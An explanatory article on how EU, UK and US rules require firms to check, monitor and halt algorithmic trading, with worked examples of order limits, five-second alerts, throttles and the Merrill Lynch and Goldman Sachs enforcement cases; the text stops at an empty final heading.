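# Human supervision of trading algorithms: real-time monitoring duties under MiFID II and the SEC market access rule

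## How automated trading works and which rules govern it

Algorithmic trading means buying and selling shares, bonds, derivatives and other financial instruments through computer programs that set some of the terms of each order, such as its timing, price or size. It is now the normal way to trade. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, treats professional trading without algorithms as an exception in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

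A faulty program can send thousands of orders before anyone notices, so regulators require firms to check orders automatically, watch live trading and be able to halt it. In the EU, these duties come from MiFID II, the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive of 2014, and from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which practitioners call RTS 6. The UK kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU. In the United States, the main rule is Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually called the market access rule. These rules try in unusual detail to hold people responsible for software that acts faster than they can. They are therefore of some interest to anyone who supervises AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps with limited human direction.

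### The path of an order

Suppose a pension fund asks a broker to sell 500,000 shares that trade at €20 each. The order's total value, called its notional value, is €10 million. Selling everything at once would push the price down, so the broker's trader spreads the sale over the day.

The trader first enters the instruction in an order management system, the software in which a firm records its orders and tracks how much of each has traded. The trader then chooses an execution algorithm. One common type aims for the volume-weighted average price and sells more when the market is busy. A simpler type sells at an even pace. Both split the large order (the parent) into many small ones (the children). At an even pace over six hours, in lots of 500 shares, the program would produce 1,000 child orders, roughly one every 22 seconds, without anyone typing them or looking at most of them.

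Each child order then passes through the firm's gateway, the connection that converts orders to a trading venue's message format and sends them under the firm's identifying code. The venue is an exchange or similar system that matches buyers with sellers in an order book. The firm can block an order until it leaves the gateway. After that, the order either trades, committing the firm to a deal with another party, or waits in the book, where the firm can cancel it. The algorithm uses the venue's replies to adjust the remaining orders.

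The European Commission distinguishes two kinds of trading algorithm in the preamble to RTS 6. An investment decision algorithm chooses what to buy or sell, and an order execution algorithm generates and submits the orders once a person or program has made that choice. A firm that trades its own money may automate both steps, in which case an order can reach the exchange without human involvement. RTS 6 covers any execution or order management system that a firm operates, so its rules apply well before an order reaches the exchange gateway.

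With direct electronic access, a client sends its own orders to the venue under the firm's trading code. These orders pass through the firm's systems in direct market access and bypass them in sponsored access, but the firm is responsible for the client's trading in both cases. RTS 6 requires the orders always to pass through pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks applied before an order reaches the venue. The firm must set these controls and keep them separate from the client's own, and only the firm may change them. A client that is an authorised EU investment firm is also subject to the algorithmic trading duties, but ESMA says this does not relieve the firm providing access of its responsibility. If the client falls outside MiFID II, the provider bears the whole responsibility.

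### What counts as algorithmic trading

Article 4(1)(39) of MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading where "a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders", with "limited or no human intervention". These parameters include whether to initiate the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The law firm Macfarlanes, in its summary of the ESMA briefing, lists the four exclusions: systems used only to route orders to venues, to process orders without determining any trading parameter, to confirm orders, or to handle executed trades.

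A program that receives a finished order, such as 1,000 shares at €20, and only chooses which exchange to forward it to, unchanged, falls outside MiFID II's definition of algorithmic trading. If the same program splits the order in two, or withdraws an unfilled remainder and resends it elsewhere because prices have moved, ESMA counts it as algorithmic trading. Most products sold as "smart" order routers probably meet the definition.

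Trading is algorithmic when a trader gives an execution algorithm a basket, which is a list of many shares to buy or sell together, and the program sets the timing and size of the child orders. This is true even if the trader chose every share and quantity and confirmed the order on screen. ESMA rejects some firms' argument that human sign-off before submission takes them outside the rules, because an algorithm has still determined some of the order's parameters. On its reading, human involvement takes a system outside the definition of algorithmic trading only where people determine all the parameters.

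This leaves the words "limited or no human intervention" with very little effect, and ESMA's briefing does not bind a court. But it fits the purpose of the rules, because a person can approve a basket without checking what the program will do with it over the next six hours. The definition does not cover an algorithm that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, provided that the execution is not algorithmic.

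Most of this argument does not arise under American law, because the market access rule does not depend on a definition of an algorithm. It applies to brokers with "market access", which the rule text reproduced in Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* defines chiefly as access to trading on an exchange or alternative trading system (a private venue that matches orders) as a member or subscriber. These brokers must control the risks of every order sent under their identifiers, whether a person or a program created it.

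### Why regulators wrote the rules

The SEC's market access rule came before MiFID II and mainly targeted sponsored access. Some brokers let clients send orders to an exchange under the broker's identifier with no checks, a practice known as "unfiltered" or "naked" access. In the release adopting the rule, the SEC (2010) warned that such a broker could be unaware of the trading in its own name and unable to control it. Other brokers relied on the client's assurance that suitable controls existed.

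The release illustrates the danger with an algorithm that malfunctions while placing 1,000 orders a second, a rate that algorithms could already exceed. If the average order were 300 shares at $20 a share and nobody caught the problem for two minutes, the algorithm would enter 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The SEC proposed the market access rule on 26 January 2010, more than three months before the flash crash of 6 May, when US markets fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered shortly afterwards. In the final release, the SEC cites the crash as an example of how quickly a price shock could spread, but does not claim that naked access caused it.

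European legislators worked on MiFID II in the years that followed, and the directive and RTS 6 have applied since January 2018. A second flash crash, in the Nordic markets in 2022, tested those rules and led ESMA and the national regulators to examine pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024. They found that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but that the way firms ran them was often inconsistent and "not always robust".

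### How the two regimes are built

Article 17 of MiFID II states the general duties of firms that trade by algorithm, provide direct electronic access or clear trades for others. RTS 6 sets out the detailed requirements. Articles 1 to 4 cover organisation: lines of accountability, the role of compliance staff, having enough staff with the necessary skills, and outsourcing, for which the firm remains fully responsible. Articles 5 to 11 cover testing, release and annual review. For instance, a firm must show every year that its systems can cope with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. Articles 12 to 18 cover controls on live trading, business continuity and IT security. The remaining chapters cover direct electronic access and clearing.

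Many of these duties vary with the "nature, scale and complexity" of the business, so two firms can comply in different ways. Still, the European Commission set many detailed requirements, including which functions in the firm must do the monitoring.

Rule 15c3-5 is short by comparison. A broker must have written controls and procedures, and keep them up, that are "reasonably designed" to contain the dangers of sending orders to the market, such as losing money or breaking trading rules. Under this wording, compliance depends on how the controls and procedures are designed, so one bad order that slips through does not by itself prove a breach, and a firm can be in breach before anything has gone wrong. The broker has more freedom than its European counterpart to choose how it complies, but less certainty that the regulator will later find its choices adequate.

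The controls must also be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". This requirement ended naked access, since a broker can no longer rely on a client's assurances. The only exception the SEC allowed is that a broker may allocate specific controls to a client that is a registered broker-dealer, if the broker has a reasonable basis for thinking that the client can apply them more effectively. The broker must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply.

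### What is in force in October 2026

Neither regime has changed in substance since the start of 2025, although regulators have been busy around the edges of both.

In the EU, Article 17 and RTS 6 remain the law. ESMA's briefing of 26 February 2026 is non-binding guidance for national regulators, without even a duty to "comply or explain". But ESMA encourages regulators to use it in inspections, so firms have good reason to take it seriously. ESMA also notes in the briefing that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI. A trading algorithm that uses machine learning falls under the same duties as any other. The EU's AI Act may add transparency duties where a system deals directly with people, but it does not currently class algorithmic trading as a high-risk use.

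In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a review of firms' trading controls on 21 August 2025. The review made no new rules, and the UK version of RTS 6 remained the standard firms must meet, according to *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. The FCA has been moving other inherited EU rules into its own Handbook. One consultation, which PYMNTS covered in *UK's FCA Seeks Comments on Streamlining Investor Protection Rules*, dealt with the MiFID Organisational Regulation. Another, *CP26/8* (2026), included parts of a different technical standard, RTS 1, but neither consultation replaces RTS 6.

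The market access rule took effect in January 2011, with compliance due that July, though the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2011) gave firms longer to meet some of its requirements. The rule had been in operation for about a year when Knight Capital's systems failed in August 2012. On 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal a separate rule that stops venues from executing trades at worse prices than those displayed elsewhere. Because the market access rule refers to that rule, the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) would also amend the market access rule.

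Brokers that route orders between venues on an exchange's behalf are currently exempt from most of the market access rule. The SEC's proposal would remove that exemption for shares and keep it for listed options. The deregulatory package would therefore, if anything, slightly widen the rule, and it would leave the broker's core duty unchanged. The comment period ended on 17 August 2026, and the SEC had not finalised the repeal when A-Team Insight published *Reg NMS Repeal Proposal Puts Routing Controls and Best-Execution Evidence Back in Focus*.

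### Controls that prevent, detect and stop

The controls on live trading serve three purposes, and a firm can be good at one and bad at another. The European Commission considered that different types of risk call for different controls. The table groups the main provisions by what they do to an order.

| Job | What happens | RTS 6 (EU and UK) | Rule 15c3-5 (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | A check blocks the order before it reaches the venue | Article 15 | Credit and capital thresholds; blocks on orders that appear erroneous |
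| Detect | Alerts or reports show staff that something is wrong | Articles 13, 16 and 17 | Immediate post-trade reports to surveillance staff |
| Stop | The firm cancels waiting orders or shuts the algorithm down | Articles 12 and 14 | No separate provision; part of the general duty to manage risk |

Preventive controls work as fast as the trading system. A limit on order value, for example, automatically rejects any order above a set amount. Its weakness is that someone chose the amount in advance and may have chosen badly.

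Detection usually depends on a person. RTS 6 requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the event. At 1,000 orders a second, the SEC's runaway algorithm could send 5,000 orders worth $30 million before the alert appeared, and somebody would still have to read it, decide whether it was genuine and act. Other forms of detection are slower by design. Surveillance for market manipulation may produce alerts the following day, while post-trade controls compare the firm's own records with those of venues and brokers to establish what it owes and owns.

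Stopping an algorithm is a separate function. The best-known tool for this is kill functionality, or the kill switch, which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Someone normally has to decide to use it, and it does not reverse completed trades, so the firm must still keep or unwind the resulting positions. Some controls combine stopping with another function. For example, RTS 6 also requires a throttle that counts how often a strategy has repeated itself and disables the system at a preset number, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

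## Limits checked before an order leaves the firm

EU, UK and US rules specify the kinds of automatic check a firm must run on its orders, but leave the firm to choose the limits. The SEC penalised Goldman Sachs in 2015 and Merrill Lynch in 2016, although both had checks of roughly the right kind. A Goldman employee had lifted some of the firm's blocks while they were stopping bad orders, and Merrill had set its limits far too high.

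### The checks in Article 15

Article 15 of RTS 6 starts with price collars, which block or cancel an order whose price falls outside a set range. If a share trades at €20 and the collar is 5%, the system rejects an order to sell at €2, a price that a misplaced decimal point could produce. The European Commission requires different ranges for different instruments, and collars that work over a period of time as well as order by order. If a firm compared each order only with the latest price, a faulty program could repeatedly sell 1% below the market, pushing the price down each time, without breaching a 5% collar.

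The next two checks cap an order's value in money and its volume, meaning the number of shares or contracts. Both are needed because an order can pass either one and fail the other. For example, an order for a million shares at €0.10 is worth only €100,000 but may exceed a week's trading volume in that share.

A fourth check caps the number of messages the firm sends to order books, counting new orders, changes and cancellations. The pension fund's sale in the earlier example, at one child order every 22 seconds, generates fewer than three new orders a minute, so a cap of 50 messages a minute would not affect it. If a program got stuck in a loop and sent 1,000 orders a second, the same cap would stop it after a twentieth of a second.

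The fifth check, the execution throttle, catches repetition that the message cap misses. Suppose a program buys 500 shares whenever the price dips by a cent, and a bug makes it treat an unchanged price as a new dip. Each order is small and sensibly priced, and the program may trade slowly enough to stay under the message cap. But the throttle counts each purchase, and the system shuts off when the count reaches a preset number.

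ESMA expects firms to apply all five checks to every instrument they trade by algorithm and to every order, whatever its size. This includes quotes from market makers (firms that continuously offer to buy and sell), because another party can trade on a quote as soon as it reaches the venue. A firm may leave out a check that does not fit its trading, or whose purpose another check already serves, but it should justify the omission in its annual self-assessment. Firms should not rely solely on the exchange's own limits.

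ESMA expects value or volume limits on both a large parent order and the child orders an algorithm splits it into, because checks on the child orders alone can miss an error in the total. If the pension fund's trader types 5,000,000 shares instead of 500,000, the algorithm still sells in lots of 500, and every lot passes. In 2022 Citigroup had no hard limit on the total value of a basket when one of its traders created one that was far too large. ESMA also expects a running total, so that an algorithm caught in a loop cannot send more than the parent order called for.

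Article 15 also requires limits on market risk and credit risk, broadly what the firm could lose if prices move or if someone fails to pay. The firm must base these limits on its capital, clearing arrangements, strategy, risk tolerance and experience, including how long it has traded by algorithm and how far it relies on outside vendors. Its systems must block orders that could breach its own risk thresholds and orders from traders who lack permission to trade the instrument.

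### Credit, capital and erroneous orders in the US rule

The first part of paragraph (c)(1) of the market access rule requires a broker to set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for trading with its own money. The broker's systems must reject any order that would take the total past the threshold. The SEC expects the broker to research a customer's business, finances and trading patterns before setting the credit threshold, document the decision, and keep checking that the threshold is still appropriate. The broker should also set narrower limits for a sector or a single security where appropriate.

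When the SEC consulted on the rule, Goldman Sachs suggested measuring compliance by executed trades, either during the day or after the close. The SEC refused because a fast program can build up a large exposure in orders before many of them trade, so a broker must count orders as they enter the market. The SEC accepted that some strategies predictably trade only a small share of the orders they send. A broker may therefore discount its open orders if it has a reasonable model of how many will trade and keeps checking the model's accuracy. Article 15 similarly requires firms to include every order in their limit calculations as soon as they send it, but it doesn't mention a discount.

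A broker may also divide a customer's credit limit among trading venues. In the SEC's example, a customer with a $1 million limit and access to five venues gets $200,000 at each. The broker cannot raise the limit at one venue to use credit left over at the other four. This method is safe and easy to run, but a customer who wants to place all its orders on one exchange can use only a fifth of its credit.

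The second part of the paragraph requires the broker to have controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders by rejecting those outside appropriate price or size limits, whether singly or over a short period, and those that appear to be duplicates. The SEC gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a limit on order value would not catch the mistake, but comparing the entered price with the quoted price would.

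Duplicates are harder to identify, because a trader may have good reason to send the same order twice. Some firms asked the SEC to drop or soften this requirement. The SEC kept it, but said a broker could tolerate far more repetition from a high-frequency trader than from a retail investor. The rule's paragraph on these controls does not name a message cap or an execution throttle, although limits "over a short period of time" can serve some of the same purpose. The SEC describes the listed controls as a baseline that a broker may need to exceed.

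### Hard blocks, soft blocks and who may release an order

ESMA's 2026 briefing defines the terms "hard block" and "soft block", which do not appear in Article 15. The briefing draws on the 2024 review of pre-trade controls, formally a Common Supervisory Action. Some law-firm notes misdate the review to 2022, the year of the Nordic flash crash. The briefing does not quantify the weaknesses regulators found, so it is hard to tell how many firms fell short or how badly.

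ESMA interprets the rules as requiring hard blocks, and it strongly recommends soft blocks. It counts a block as hard only if it stops the order and nobody on the trading desk can override it. Traders should also be unable to get around a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones. Where possible, ESMA wants firms to write the limit into the algorithm's code.

A soft block uses a lower threshold and warns the trader, who may go ahead anyway. The warning should also reach the staff who monitor live trading, and a run of soft blocks should prompt them to look for unusual activity. ESMA recommends that firms make overriding take some effort, for instance by requiring the trader to re-enter the order's details. This seems sensible, since a trader can click through a warning without reading it but is more likely to spot an extra zero when retyping the number. The SEC suggested in 2010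 that brokers might want a similar early warning as an order total approached its threshold.

A hard block sometimes stops an order that the firm wants to send, such as an unusually large but genuine sale. Article 15(6) of RTS 6 allows the firm to override the block temporarily, for a specific trade, in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the override and a designated individual must authorise it, so a trader cannot release an order alone. RTS 6 does not expressly require the designated individual to come from outside the trading desk, but ESMA's view of what counts as a hard block suggests that they should.

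Releasing a single order is different from changing the limit. ESMA expects risk management and compliance to take part in any change to a hard limit. It does not accept a trader's override, even with a third party's consent, unless someone has first reviewed the limit thoroughly.

Under Article 15, releasing a single blocked order takes both risk management and a designated individual. The provision on throttles mentions only a designated member of staff for switching a whole trading system back on, even though this could do much more damage. ESMA partly fills this gap by expecting firms to have written procedures for what happens after a throttle triggers, in proportion to the possible disruption.

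### Choosing the number

A hypothetical broker's desk receives 400 client orders a day, worth between €50,000 and €20 million. Twenty of them exceed €5 million. About once a month (20 trading days, or 8,000 orders), someone types an extra zero, which makes an order ten times too large. The table compares three possible limits on order value.

| Limit per order | Genuine orders stopped in a month | Extra-zero errors stopped |
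|---|---|---|
| €5 million | 400 | Those on orders meant to exceed €500,000 |
| €25 million | None | Those on orders meant to exceed €2.5 million |
| €250 million | None | None |

The €5 million limit stops the most errors, but at best one alert in 401 is for a real error. If the limit is a soft block, a trader who dismisses every alert unread will be right at least 400 times out of 401, and will probably learn to do that. If it is a hard block, risk management must verify 20 releases a day, which makes it hard to call any of them exceptional. Eventually someone will ask for a higher limit or a quicker way to bypass the control.

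At €250 million the limit never triggers, because even the desk's largest genuine order, entered with an extra zero, comes to only €200 million. A manager reading the monthly report would see no breaches and might take this as a good sign.

A hard block at €25 million suits this desk much better, perhaps with a soft block at €15 million. If two genuine orders a day exceed €15 million, traders get about 40 warnings a month, few enough to read. But if someone enters a €1 million order as €10 million, these limits won't catch it, and any limit low enough to catch it would also stop the desk's genuine orders of that size.

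A volume limit can stop an order that is too large by mistake. Suppose about 100,000 of a company's shares trade each day, and an order meant to be for 50,000 shares is entered as 500,000. A limit of one day's average volume would allow the intended order but stop the mistaken one. The New York Stock Exchange's list of risk controls for its members includes a limit of this type, which caps an order at a percentage of the share's average daily volume. Brokers can use such tools as part of their compliance, but the SEC still holds them responsible for having suitable controls.

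ESMA leaves the figures to each firm but expects a documented method based on quantitative data. The method should take account of the type of trading, the instruments and venues, the firm's risk appetite, and liquidity and price volatility. ESMA also expects firms to consider the trading signals their algorithms act on, including signals from AI systems. Trading, risk management and compliance staff should set and review the limits together, with support from IT. This mix makes sense because traders know what a normal order looks like but also lose out when a limit blocks their orders.

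Firms that buy their software or outsource their trading should also help calibrate the limits, not simply accept the supplier's settings. If a firm outsources risk management, even to another company in its group, it needs someone in-house who contributes to the limits from a risk perspective.

Firms should test the checks before using them, after any major change to the algorithm that runs them, and after an incident or market shift that casts doubt on them. How often firms recalibrate the checks should depend on how quickly the underlying conditions change. ESMA sets no fixed interval, but considers it good practice to update limits during the day, where feasible, as the firm measures how its own orders affect the market.

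Firms should also record how often each limit triggers and use these counts when they review the limit. A count of zero could mean that the desk made no mistakes or that no realistic mistake would reach the limit. To tell which, the firm has to compare the limit with its largest genuine orders and with plausible errors.

### Merrill Lynch's limits

The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014 that Merrill Lynch's checks failed to prevent because the limits were too high. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, the firm allowed a single order of 5 million shares, about 63 days' worth of trading. Some strategies had limits of 25 million shares. Merrill cut these to 50,000 after the SEC began investigating, which suggests that the original limits were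 far higher than the business needed.

*Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a post on the securities-law blog SEC Actions, reports that the firm had four hard blocks, covering order quantity, order value, limit price and duplicate orders. Senior managers of the business units chose many of the thresholds. ESMA's insistence on involving risk management and compliance would now count against that arrangement. For most orders in institutional share trading, the value limit was $250 million and the quantity limit was between 5 million and 25 million shares.

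Two of the errors show that orders small enough to get through such ceilings can still move prices sharply. In September 2012 a trader sent a customer's order for 200,000 shares of Tyco International to the market for immediate execution, although the customer had wanted it spread over the day. The price rose 4% in less than two seconds. In April 2013 the firm used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, and the price fell by more than 99%, also in less than two seconds. Both orders were less than a tenth of a 5-million-share limit.

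A tighter limit on the parent order might not have prevented the Tyco error, because 200,000 shares was the right quantity. The mistake was sending them all at once. A limit on the size of any single order sent for immediate execution could have stopped it, which is a good reason to check child orders as well as parent orders, as ESMA insists.

SEC Actions recounts that Merrill's periodic reviews confirmed that its controls were in place and functioning as expected, but did not consider whether the thresholds were effective. The controls did work in a narrow sense, since a 5-million-share limit would have stopped an order for 6 million shares.

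Merrill paid the SEC $12.5 million, then the largest penalty under the market access rule, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also found that the firm had breached the annual CEO certification requirement in 2013 and 2014. Bats, NYSE and Nasdaq's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016) announced a separate fine for breaches of the same rule and of the exchanges' supervision rules.

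### Goldman Sachs and the lifted blocks

On 20 August 2013, a configuration error in new Goldman Sachs software turned the firm's conditional options offers into live orders, all priced at $1. The software was meant to match these offers with client orders, and the offers were supposed to stay inside the firm until a client order matched them. The SEC (2015) found that Goldman sent about 16,000 of these orders to the options exchanges in less than an hour before the market opened.

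Goldman had price checks, but their ranges before the market opened were unreasonably wide. According to the SEC, ranges like those the firm used during normal trading hours would have stopped thousands of the orders. This calibration problem differed from Merrill's because Goldman's settings were workable for part of the day.

Goldman also had circuit breakers that shut off outgoing options messages when they exceeded a certain rate. These tripped, but an employee lifted several of them. He worked in Mission Control, a unit that monitored the bank's trading systems, and he believed he had the authority and met no objection from colleagues, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). Goldman had a policy on lifting the blocks but had not properly circulated it, and the staff responsible did not fully understand it. *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based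 on Market Access Rule*, a post on the blog SEC Actions, adds that control staff lifted the blocks repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterward.

The European release procedure would have fit this case poorly. Article 15(6) covers a specific trade that the firm has reviewed and still wants to make, whereas lifting a circuit breaker releases every order held behind it, including orders nobody has examined. Still, a second person from risk management, asked to verify the release, would have had a reason to ask why so many options orders were priced at exactly $1.

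About 1.5 million contracts, representing 150 million shares, traded within minutes of the open. Goldman faced a potential loss of $500 million, which fell to about $38 million after exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades. It paid a $7 million penalty, again without admitting or denying the findings.

The SEC also found a weakness in how Goldman enforced its capital limit, though it did not contribute to the incident. Goldman calculated its use of the limit only every 30 minutes, and for several months it left some business units out of the calculation. It could not automatically stop orders once it passed the limit. At the SEC's illustrative rate of 1,000 orders a second, a runaway program could send 1.8 million orders between calculations. Knight Capital had a related weakness in 2012, when it had not linked its capital limit to the systems that sent its orders.

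## What real-time monitoring requires

Pre-trade limits let through any order that falls within them, even one the firm did not mean to send, as happened with Merrill Lynch's Qualys order. Article 16 of RTS 6 therefore requires people to monitor algorithmic trading in real time and to step in when it goes wrong. The UK version of the article still has the European Commission's original wording.

### What firms must watch, and when

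Article 16(1) requires a firm to monitor all algorithmic trading under its trading code whenever it is sending orders to venues, including late in the evening if it trades derivatives then. The duty extends to clients with direct electronic access, so a broker must also watch orders from algorithms that it did not write and may not understand.

Staff look for "signs of disorderly trading", which Article 16 does not define. A sudden burst of orders would presumably count, and so would a price that keeps falling while the firm's algorithm keeps selling.

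If the firm or its clients trade across several markets, asset classes or products, the monitoring must cover them together. Suppose a program buys shares in Paris and sells index futures in Frankfurt to protect against a general fall in prices. If the futures orders start failing, the Paris screen will still show ordinary purchases and the Frankfurt screen will show very little. Only someone who sees both screens will notice that the firm is building up a large unprotected position.

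### The trader and the independent watcher

Under Article 16(2), the trader in charge of the algorithm must monitor it, and so must either the firm's risk management function or an independent risk control function set up for the purpose. The trader knows best what the algorithm should be doing and can usually tell unusual behaviour from heavy activity. But the trader also has more reason than someone from risk management to delay switching it off, because the trader may lose money by doing so and might have to explain the fault to a manager afterwards.

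The second monitoring function must not depend on the trader in the firm's hierarchy and must be able to challenge the trader. ESMA adds in its 2026 briefing that this function should take no direct part in the trader's activity and should have the powers, tools and procedures to challenge the trader effectively. It gives the head of the trading desk and the IT function as examples of who would not qualify. A desk head doesn't report to the trader but shares responsibility for the same business. ESMA does not regard the IT function as having the power to challenge a trader independently, even though IT staff may be the first to notice a system malfunction.

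An outside company can act as the second watcher. This could help a small firm whose founder runs the main algorithm, since every colleague reports to the founder.

Article 16(2) gives the second watcher the right to "challenge" a trader, but not an express veto. However, Article 16(3) requires the staff in charge of real-time monitoring, which includes both watchers, to respond to problems in a timely manner and start remedial action where necessary. A risk officer who phones the trader and simply accepts that everything is fine may therefore not have done enough. The safest arrangement is to let either watcher halt the algorithm alone.

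### Acting on a problem and staying reachable

A monitoring alert can lead to much broader action than a pre-trade block, which stops one order. ESMA expects the firm to define this action in advance. The firm might stop the algorithm in one instrument, in one market or for one client, or stop using it altogether. It might also cancel open orders, withdraw from the market or use the kill switch. Deciding this beforehand means staff don't have to debate the options while orders are still going out.

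Article 16(4) requires that regulators and trading venues can reach the monitoring staff at all times, because outsiders sometimes notice a problem first. Where relevant, the firm's market access provider, clearing members (which settle trades on others' behalf) and central counterparties (which stand between buyers and sellers) must also be able to reach them. Clearing members and central counterparties have good reason to want this access, since they can lose money if a firm runs up trades it cannot pay for.

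The firm must identify its communication channels and test them periodically, including its contact procedures outside trading hours. The tests should show that staff with enough authority can reach each other in time, so a night desk that can only take messages would be of little use. The monitoring duty applies only while the firm is sending orders, but the communication duty continues afterwards because a clearing member may discover a problem with the afternoon's trades that evening.

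### The five-second alert

Article 16(5) requires systems that alert staff to unanticipated trading by an algorithm. The systems must also alert staff when an algorithm or a client's order triggers a circuit breaker, which a venue uses to halt or restrain trading after a sharp price move. The alert must come within five seconds of the "relevant event". The firm must also have a process for taking remedial action "as soon as possible" after an alert, but the European Commission set no time limit for that action.

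It is also unclear when the five seconds begin. One duplicate order looks normal, and a pattern appears only after several. If a firm sets its system to raise an alert at the 300th similar order in a minute, the relevant event is arguably the 300th order, by which point the firm has already sent 299 others. A firm with badly chosen thresholds could therefore meet the five-second limit on every alert and still detect faults late.

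In the best case, the system recognises a fault from the first order. If an algorithm is sending 200 faulty orders a second, each for 500 shares at €20 (€10,000), it will have sent 1,000 orders worth €10 million by the time the alert is due, five seconds later. If a person needs another minute to read the alert, decide that it is genuine and stop the algorithm, the total reaches 13,000 orders worth €130 million. An execution throttle set at 500 repetitions would stop the algorithm after 2.5 seconds, with €5 million of orders sent.

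Training staff to react in 30 seconds instead of a minute does not help much, because the algorithm still sends 7,000 orders in that time, 14 times as many as the throttle allows. The comparison is very different for a slow fault, such as when the same algorithm sends one bad order every ten seconds.

| What stops the algorithm | At 200 orders a second | At one order every 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
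| Throttle at 500 repetitions | 500 orders, after 2.5 seconds | 500 orders, after about 83 minutes |
| Person, 60 seconds after a five-second alert | 13,000 orders, after 65 seconds | 7 orders, after 65 seconds |

With these settings, the throttle and the person would stop the algorithm at the same time if it sent about 7.7 orders a second (500 orders divided by 65 seconds). The person would stop it sooner at lower rates, while the throttle would be faster at higher ones. The table somewhat overstates how quickly the person would act, because slow faults are harder to recognise and the alert may come late or not at all. Still, a firm that relied on throttles alone would be badly exposed to errors that develop at an ordinary pace.

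Even after the throttle switches the system off for the fast fault, staff still have a good deal to do. Some of the 500 orders may have traded and others may be waiting in the order book. Someone has to decide which orders to cancel and whether to keep, hedge or sell the shares. Someone also has to check whether other algorithms use the same faulty code. Before the designated member of staff turns the system back on, someone has to establish whether there was a fault at all, since 500 quick trades after a surprise interest rate decision might be the strategy working as intended. These judgements take minutes or hours.

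### Surveillance for manipulation and checks on exposure

Article 13 also requires firms to monitor trading, but for market manipulation and on a much slower timetable. Suppose a trader places large sell orders he does not intend to execute, buys at the lower price they produce, and then cancels them. Each order may be valid and within every limit. The evidence of manipulation is in the pattern, which may extend over several products or accounts.

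Firms must therefore run an automated surveillance system that covers all their trading, algorithmic or not, and that can replay and analyse past orders. Its alerts may arrive at the start of the next trading day, or at the end of the next trading day if the process is partly manual. Staff compare anything suspicious with the firm's other trading and report possible breaches to the compliance function, which decides whether to inform the venue or file a suspicious transaction report. The firm must review once a year how well the system avoids false alarms and missed cases.

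The difference in timing makes sense because a runaway algorithm does more damage every second, while the evidence for a manipulation case will still be available the next day. But the same behaviour can matter for both purposes. An algorithm that floods a venue with orders and cancels them may be broken or working as designed, and ESMA wants the staff who handle real-time alerts to be aware of the link with the market abuse rules.

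Article 17 requires the firm to run continuous controls on what it owes and owns after its orders have traded, including maximum positions in derivatives. When a control triggers, the firm must take appropriate action, which may mean adjusting the algorithm or shutting it down. The trader responsible and the risk control function again share the monitoring.

The firm must also reconcile its own trading logs with information from venues, brokers and clearing members. If a gateway fault loses the venue's confirmations, an algorithm may treat a completed purchase of 10,000 shares as failed and send the order again. After 20 such purchases, the venue's records would show 200,000 shares, while the firm's would show no position. Staff who look only at the firm's records could miss this.

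When those other parties provide their information in real time, the firm must reconcile in real time too. The assessment of market and credit risk can be less frequent, even though Article 17 calls it "continuous". ESMA's *“Continuous” assessment and monitoring of market and credit risk* (2017) allows checks during the day or at its end, as appropriate, for the firm as a whole. The firm must still be able to calculate its own exposure, and that of each trader and client, in real time if necessary, for example when a regulator asks for it.

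### Must someone watch the screen?

It can be hard to tell whether a firm is complying with Article 16. For example, a trader might leave an algorithm running during a 20-minute lunch, with alerts sent to a phone that can also switch the algorithm off. Meanwhile, a colleague from risk management is in a meeting, with the same alerts on a laptop.

On a strict reading, the trader and the risk function should both be watching. Article 16 assigns them real-time monitoring for as long as the firm sends orders. Under Article 13, by contrast, an automated system does the monitoring and people follow up its alerts, and Article 16 could have been written the same way. The real-time alerts are meant "to assist staff" in identifying unanticipated activity, which suggests that staff are already looking for it. There is also a practical argument for this reading, because an alert covers only a condition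 that someone thought to program, and a person looking at the market might notice something else.

The looser reading requires only that alerts promptly reach people who can act on them. Article 16 mentions neither screens nor constant attention. Nobody can read 200 orders a second, so monitoring at that speed has to rely on software to summarise the trading and flag what looks wrong. The five-second deadline also makes most sense if alerts are how staff normally find out about a problem. The tested procedures for staff to reach each other are only weak evidence that they may leave their screens, because the procedures also cover emergencies outside trading hours.

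ESMA has not settled the matter. In its 2026 briefing, it describes the duty as one to "install a real time monitoring system" and accepts that the resources a firm puts into monitoring alerts may vary with its type of trading. Both passages give some support to the looser reading, though neither addresses the question directly. In a 2017 answer, ESMA allowed firms to check their exposure periodically because Article 17 does not require that assessment to run constantly in real time. Article 16 expressly requires real-time monitoring, so the answer doesn't help a firm that wants to check its algorithms only now and then. In the UK, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) mentions continuous monitoring only in passing, as one way firms prevent disorderly trading.

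The looser reading is probably right, but it is still demanding. Whenever the firm sends orders, a person from each function should be on duty, receive alerts immediately, and have the authority and means to act on them. The trader at lunch probably meets this standard if the phone can stop the algorithm, but not if it can only display an email. The case of the colleague in the meeting is less clear, since an alert on a laptop doesn't help someone who is giving a presentation. Until a regulator or court decides the question, a cautious firm will keep people at their desks.

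### The American approach

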